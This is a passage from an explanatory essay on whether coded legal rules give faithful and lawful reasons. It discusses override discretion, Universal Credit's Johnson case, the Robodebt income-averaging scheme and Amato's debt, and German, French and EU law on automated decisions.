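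Other experiments show that models do respond to facts outside the legal rules in some settings, though not necessarily to the ones they should. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political views and backgrounds, and collected 432,000 decisions. These simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants from the opposite background and more lenient towards those from their own. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that the five models it tested were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one impressive trait colours the whole judgment, but more prone to the "virtuous victim" effect, in which people credit someone with better character for having been wronged.

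The war crimes experiment also can't show that the judges' flexibility was wise. A good judge would not be swayed by a defendant's pleasant manner, which has no bearing on whether a precedent applies, but would respond to facts like Johnson's pay dates, which showed that the rule wasn't serving its purpose.

### Can designers put the judgment back?

The simplest reply to these objections is to have the program give a conditional answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". A person decides whether the condition is met and the program draws the conclusion, so nobody has to override the program. The stated reasons remain faithful if the record includes the person's answer and the grounds for it.

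Conditional answers only help with terms that the coder recognised as vague. Bench-Capon and Visser describe programs with partial definitions, which leave more room for cases the coder didn't foresee. For the heating grant, one rule could count a privately owned flat as a person's own home, and another could exclude a registered care home. Neither rule applies to the houseboat, so the program gives no answer. This is much better than a false "no", but it doesn't help Johnson or the man with the compensation, because no term in their cases was unclear.

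Designers can also have the system refer hard cases to people, and some countries' statutes require this for discretionary decisions. But hard cases can be difficult to recognise. Johnson's looked easy, since the computer had accurate figures and a clear rule. In 2012, officials designing Universal Credit considered having the system flag large changes in earnings for investigation, because a minister was worried that claimants would take big bonuses and low salaries to increase their benefits. The final scheme didn't include the flag, which might also have caught the months that contained two of Johnson's paydays.

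Referring a case to a person need not make the program's reasons unfaithful. The program can record what triggered the referral, and the cases it decides itself still have faithful derivations. The person who decides a referred case also gives reasons, but as with any human decision, those may not be the real ones.

A general power to override the program's result whenever officials think it unfair does more damage. One official might pay the man who has £5,300 in savings and write that the council should disregard compensation for its own mistakes. That is a good reason, and the council can add it to the program for everyone. Another official might get the same result by entering his savings as £4,700, which produces a derivation that looks perfect but relies on a false figure.

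The power also affects people who don't benefit from it. A second man might have the same savings and compensation, but an official who leaves the refusal alone. His letter states that his savings are over the limit and omits the other part of the explanation, which is that the official chose not to help. A stranger with the rules and the facts can no longer work out the verdict, so the letter fails the recomputation test. To repair this, officials would have to give a reason when they refuse a request for an exception as well as when they grant one.

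People don't always use such discretion well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes American judges who released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of crime at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not mainly the most dangerous. The review also covers a study in which an algorithm's bail recommendations had a higher error rate than the judges' decisions. This evidence is indirect, because these algorithms predict behaviour and don't apply legal rules, but it suggests that the effect of an override depends heavily on who makes it and what they override.

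Coded exceptions avoid the problem because each exception becomes another step in the derivation. The government took this approach after *Johnson*. New legislation reallocates the affected monthly earnings to another period, according to a ministerial answer (UK Parliament, *Parliamentary Written Question*, 2020). The stated reasons remain faithful to the decision procedure, and everyone in the same position gets the same result.

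But someone has to discover the need for an exception first, and Johnson waited almost three years for her judgment. The new legislation applied to future cases. The Upper Tribunal (2023) set aside a claimant's Universal Credit decisions from 2020 and sent them back to be made again. Some exceptions also come from law that no coder would have thought to include. In the Alaska case, one question was whether to measure the three miles from the shore or from the end of a mile-long pier. The federal government argued for an exception to the usual rule, relying on a statute about the Trans-Alaska pipeline, the Army engineers' powers over navigable waters, and judge-made rules about officials who ignore regulations. The special master's report cited more than forty statutes.

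### Flexible formalisations

In *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, Lawsky (2024) proposes coding tax law to serve many purposes. She calls a tax form a rigid formalisation because it has little use beyond being filled in. A flexible one could calculate tax, explain the result, test a bill for mistakes and search for loopholes. "Flexible" refers to this range of uses, and the coded rules are as strict as any others.

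Her proposal does leave room for judgment. The code would leave deliberately ambiguous terms such as "gift" undefined and ask the user for the amount. Where coders had to resolve an accidental ambiguity, the generated explanation would show taxpayers if that choice affected what they owed. This would reveal some of the choices that derivations usually hide.

Coding a bill while Congress is drafting it would also catch some rules that defeat their own purpose. In 2017 Congress created a tax credit that in some circumstances depended on a person earning less than the "exemption amount", but the same law set that amount at $0 for every year the credit would exist. Nobody can earn less than $0, so the literal wording ruled out the credit in all those circumstances. The tax authority later fixed the mistake. A program applying the statute would have refused the credit in each such case with a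 valid derivation, but a few test cases would have revealed the problem before the law passed. Lawsky sees coding during drafting as returning decisions to Congress that agencies and courts now make for it.

She doesn't think code can replace standards. If anyone can run the tax code on a computer, they can easily find combinations of provisions that avoid tax. She suggests that Congress might need a general rule against abuse, which would require courts to strike down some transactions that comply with the law's wording. Such a rule would put into statute the sort of judgment the Supreme Court made in *Gregory v. Helvering*, where the taxpayer's steps fitted the wording but had no business purpose.

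Such a rule lets courts override a valid derivation. The reasons can stay faithful if the court states why the transaction was abusive, because the taxpayer can then see both the derivation and why the court departed from it. But the program's original answer, that no tax was due, was incomplete because it omitted the condition "unless a court finds the arrangement abusive."

### When is rigidity worth having?

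There is a reasonable case for accepting some rigidity, because a fixed rule tells people where they stand before they act and treats them the same whether or not they are likeable. Someone who turns 66 in March knows that the council will refuse her a heating grant if she applies in February, and can plan for it. The war crimes experiment suggests that discretion can be less even-handed, since a defendant there did better with the judges for being sympathetic. Discretion also tends to favour people who can present their circumstances well or pay someone to do it for them.

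Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* is more optimistic. It expects computers to reduce the conflict between clarity and flexibility through "computable standards and dynamic rules", which would take many factors into account and still give clear answers. A simple example would be a speed limit that changes with the weather. Drivers could know the limit at any moment, but somebody would still have to decide in advance how much rain justifies a lower one.

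Consistency and notice are benefits, but a rigid rule doesn't always provide them. The Universal Credit formula was the same for everyone, yet Woods's sister, whose assessment period began on the 15th, never had the problem. Nobody at the Jobcentre warned Johnson that her application date could affect what she received. Once Woods understood the rule, she closed her claim to start again on a better date, but the system linked her new claim to the old one and gave her the same dates.

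## Is a faithful derivation a good enough legal reason?

The program that calculated Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit at least followed the regulations. But a program can apply a rule that appears in no law, and its derivation is then an accurate record of how it reached an unlawful decision.

The law may require reasons to be true to the decision, to state lawful grounds for it, and to be clear enough for the person affected to understand and challenge. Faithfulness by construction guarantees only the first of these. Suppose the council adds a line to its heating-grant program that refuses anyone who has been refused before, and prints that line in its letters. The letters are true and clear, but the council's written conditions don't allow the refusal. If the council instead applies the right conditions and sends applicants a page of source code, the reasons are true and lawful, but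 few pensioners could use them in an appeal. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla similarly criticise research on explainable AI for mostly testing whether an explanation matches the model or makes sense to users, when a legal reviewer also has to trace it to a source of law.

### Robodebt's averaging rule

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme under which the Australian government tried to recover overpaid benefits between 2015 and 2019. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings themselves, while the tax office had totals from employers, often for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes how the Department of Human Services compared the two:

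1. It took a person's income for the year from the tax office's records.
2. It divided that income evenly over the year's fortnights.
3. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that the report had been correct.
5. If the person didn't manage this, it recalculated the benefit from the average and demanded the difference.

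Let $x_i$ be the income in fortnight $i$, $Y$ the income for the year, and $b(x)$ the benefit due to someone who earns $x$ in a fortnight. For a person who reported correctly, the supposed debt over the set $B$ of fortnights on benefits is

$$D = \sum_{i \in B} \bigl(b(x_i) - b(Y/26)\bigr).$$

The Social Security Act 1991 bases the benefit on $x_i$, and the scheme replaced it with $Y/26$.

This example uses an invented benefit of $500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. All three people in the table report their income correctly.

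| Income over the year | Benefit paid | Benefit after averaging | Apparent debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing (on benefits for the second half only) | $6,500 | $3,900 | $2,600 |
| $0 and $1,300 in alternate fortnights (claiming all year) | $6,500 | $5,850 | $650 |
| $0 and $200 in alternate fortnights (claiming all year) | $12,350 | $13,000 | −$650 |

The first person earned $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. An income of $500 would reduce the benefit by $200, so the rule produces a $200 overpayment for each of 13 fortnights when this person earned nothing.

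In the last row, averaging suggests that the government owes the recipient money, but the scheme issued only debts and no credits. The statistician Noel Cressie explains in the University of Wollongong's *Robodebt not only broke the laws of the land* that errors in both directions follow from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages and curves. They arise here because the benefit formula changes slope at $100, where the reduction starts, and again at $1,100, where the benefit reaches zero.

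### Deanna Amato's debt

The result could be far from the truth, as Deanna Amato's case shows. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), she worked at a café throughout the 2011–12 financial year and earned $24,811. She also received Austudy, a benefit for older students, from April to June 2012. The department later averaged her earnings over the whole year, which gave about $950 a fortnight, and used that figure instead of the amounts she had reported.

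According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), filed on her behalf, the department demanded $2,924.28, more than the $2,882.20 it had paid her, because it had also counted a fortnight for which she received nothing. It added a $291.10 penalty because she hadn't answered its letters, which it had sent to an address she left in 2014. She found out about the debt after the department had taken her $1,709.87 tax refund.

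The department used its legal powers to get her pay details from her employer only after she sued. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) reports that the department then cut the debt to $1.48 and later dropped it. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the court declared the original demand unlawful.

The department's notices did not explain how it had calculated the debt. If they had included the averaging rule, the rule would have passed both the recomputation test and the change test. Anyone who knew the rule, Amato's annual income and her weeks on Austudy could have worked out the same debt, and changing the rule would have changed the debt. The University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021) quotes the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel making much the same point: "the technology did what it was asked very effectively."

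### The Royal Commission's findings

A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Before the scheme, officials reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notifications a week. By late January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

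Cressie estimates that about 470,000 of 567,000 averaged debts, or roughly 83%, were false. That figure doesn't mean 470,000 people owed nothing. Averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the Royal Commission accepted that some recipients had been overpaid. They too couldn't find out how much they owed or why.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Under the Act, the government must establish that a debt exists. Robodebt presumed one unless people could produce payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

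### Would coding the Act have exposed the error?

Some rules-as-code researchers think better software design would have prevented much of this. *Submission* (2023), by AUSCL, a computers-and-law society, and the UNSW Allens Hub, a university research centre, argues that independent experts could have proved from the start that averaging was flawed if the department had published its coded rules. Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf, the makers of DataLex, write in *Applying the Rule of Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2023) that their proposals, which include coding legislation section by section, "would be effective to avoid Robodebt-like errors from recurring."

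Someone who codes the Act's income test has to write a rule about income in a fortnight. Amato's lawyers pointed out that the Act allows officials to spread income over longer periods, but only in specific situations that didn't apply to her. A coder who kept one rule for each provision would have had rules for spreading income in those situations, but none for spreading ordinary wages. The line of code that divides annual income by 26 would have had no section to cite, and an auditor could have searched for lines without a citation.

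But the error could also have entered as a factual input. A perfect encoding of the Act would require Amato's earnings for each fortnight, and an official could enter "$950". Every rule in the derivation would still cite a genuine provision. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the court similarly found "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight. To catch this, the program must also record the evidence for each input. AUSCL and the Allens Hub ask for that, so their proposal is stronger than coding the statute alone.

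More seriously, people in government already knew about the problem. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. A document sent to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The Cabinet proposal a month later did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the staff preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

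The Ombudsman's inquiry is evidence against relying on expert scrutiny of code. His office examined the scheme's business rules and concluded in April 2017 that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements." Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Critics had publicly attacked averaging since December 2016, but the practice continued for almost three more years.

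Publishing the code would still have helped. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside some debts because averaging couldn't prove them, but the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The department corrected the individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. If the rule had been public, any recipient's lawyer could have made the same argument, and officials would have found it harder to claim that nothing about the assessment of income had changed. It seems likely that publication would have shortened the scheme, but much less likely that it would have prevented it, since the officials were willing to hide legal advice.

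AUSCL and the Allens Hub also drafted a model notice telling people that the department has averaged their income and assumed it was constant. Amato would have spotted the mistake at once if she had received this notice, but it would have gone to her old address. Even though the notice would be true and easy to understand, the debt would still be unlawful. The submission concedes that a traceable decision can apply an unjust law.

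The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, few of which concern software. One is that automated systems should have a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation and published business rules that independent experts can examine. Others address whether the rule itself is lawful. For example, proposals should go to Cabinet with legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and the tribunal should publish its important first-level decisions.

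### What German, French and EU law requires

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, permits a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of judgment". The latter term covers only assessments that German courts largely leave to the authority, such as some examination marks. Courts review most vague statutory terms in full, so section 35a doesn't clearly stop a program from deciding whether a sheltered flat is someone's "own home".

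It wouldn't necessarily stop averaging either, because calculating a benefit from someone's income involves no discretion. It also requires a legal provision permitting automation, but a legislature could pass one without noticing an error in the formula. Social benefits have their own rule anyway, in the German Social Code, which allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case.

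Section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act also requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant information from the person that the automatic process wouldn't pick up. This might have helped someone in Johnson's position to be heard, though it wouldn't have changed the rule. Section 39 lets an authority leave out the reasons for an automated decision if the circumstances don't call for them. German law is therefore stricter about which decisions a machine may make than about what the authority must explain.

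France puts more weight on explanation. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public authorities make more decisions by algorithm alone, but interpreted it strictly. Officials must have enough control over the algorithm, and any changes to it, to explain to people in detail and intelligibly how it was applied to them. An algorithm therefore can't be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without their control and approval, or if the authority has to keep its workings secret. Someone who appeals to the authority is entitled to a fresh decision that doesn't rest on the algorithm alone.

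A coded statute can meet the French conditions quite easily, because its rules change only when somebody edits them and each step can include a citation to a provision. But officials still have to understand the code, and few people could understand the French income tax program.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment judged her credit too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, which rules out a plausible account of some other procedure. The explanation must also be concise and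 intelligible, and the court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

So a complete derivation can be too long to give as a reason. Peter's proof of citizenship is short enough to give to Peter, but a tax calculation with thousands of steps is not. An agency then has to choose which steps to include and which to leave out.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the change test, but the averaging example shows a weakness in it. The department could truthfully tell the first person in the table, "You would owe nothing if you had earned no more than $2,600 that year." That sentence is clear, but it hides what is wrong with the debt because it varies only the data and not the rule. The department would also have to explain the averaging, and the court's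 reference to the principles actually applied supports asking for that explanation.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency might try to avoid it by having an official approve each result. The same court limited that option in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

### Coded statutes under the EU AI Act

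The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI. Its list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and systems that help courts apply the law to facts. Suppliers and users of these systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs and arrange for human oversight. Anyone seriously harmed by a resulting decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list.

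All of this depends on whether the program is an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as decisions. Its preamble says that the definition shouldn't cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It also says that inference can include logic-based approaches that work from encoded knowledge.

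These statements point to different conclusions for the designs in this reference. The heating-grant formula, or a benefit calculation in OpenFisca, almost certainly falls outside the Act because it only carries out arithmetic that people wrote. The nationality program is harder to classify because people wrote all its rules, but it chains them together to search for a proof. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. That description fits MYCIN, which worked in much the same way as the nationality program. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

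A system in which a language model supplies the facts and a solver applies coded law is clearly AI, since the model infers its answers. It is less clear whether a system counts as AI when a language model writes the code once and the agency then runs it unchanged. The finished program only executes fixed rules, but those rules were not defined "solely by natural persons". An agency could argue that its staff adopted the rules as their own by checking and approving them. The strength of that argument would depend on how thoroughly they checked.

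Robodebt would probably have escaped the Act. Reclaiming benefits is on the high-risk list, but Robodebt did it with a simple formula that divided annual income by 26. One defence of this result is that the Act is meant for systems whose behaviour nobody wrote down, while ordinary administrative law and data protection law already apply to the rest. The exemption also gives agencies a reason to prefer explicit rules, which others can inspect more easily than a neural network. But it applies whether or not anyone inspects the rules, and the simplicity of a formula does not help a person charged with a false debt.

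A 2024 amendment to Australia's privacy law requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make, whether or not the programs count as AI. The amendment doesn't require them to give reasons for particular decisions.

### Must a person make the decision?

Even reasons that are true, lawful and clear might not be enough if the law requires a person to have thought about the case. AUSCL and the Allens Hub describe a 2018 Australian case in which a taxpayer named Pintarich received an automated letter that appeared to carry a senior tax official's signature. The Full Federal Court held that the letter wasn't a valid decision because no mental process lay behind it, which protected the agency that had sent the letter and meant that Pintarich couldn't rely on it.

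Legislatures can avoid this result by deeming a person to have made the computer's decision. Mowbray and colleagues note that dozens of Australian federal provisions do this, so the usual legal duties of a human decision-maker apply. Deeming makes someone answerable even though nobody has deliberated. Avery suggests that law's authority may depend on human participation. If so, a machine could reproduce legal reasoning perfectly and its output might still not be law in the full sense.

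Avery's concern is more serious when a language model decides what is reasonable than when a program applies a coded statute. Legislators have already debated the statute's rules, and applying them to undisputed facts leaves little to deliberate about. Robodebt is also a reason not to expect too much from human participation. By the time the department reached Amato's file, the process was only partly automated. A compliance officer calculated a provisional debt, left her two phone messages and checked her records. Under the manual, officers were to treat averaged income as accurate enough if nobody replied, and not to rely on the earnings a person had originally reported unless they could verify them in conversation. The officer applied the average less than an hour after leaving the second message.
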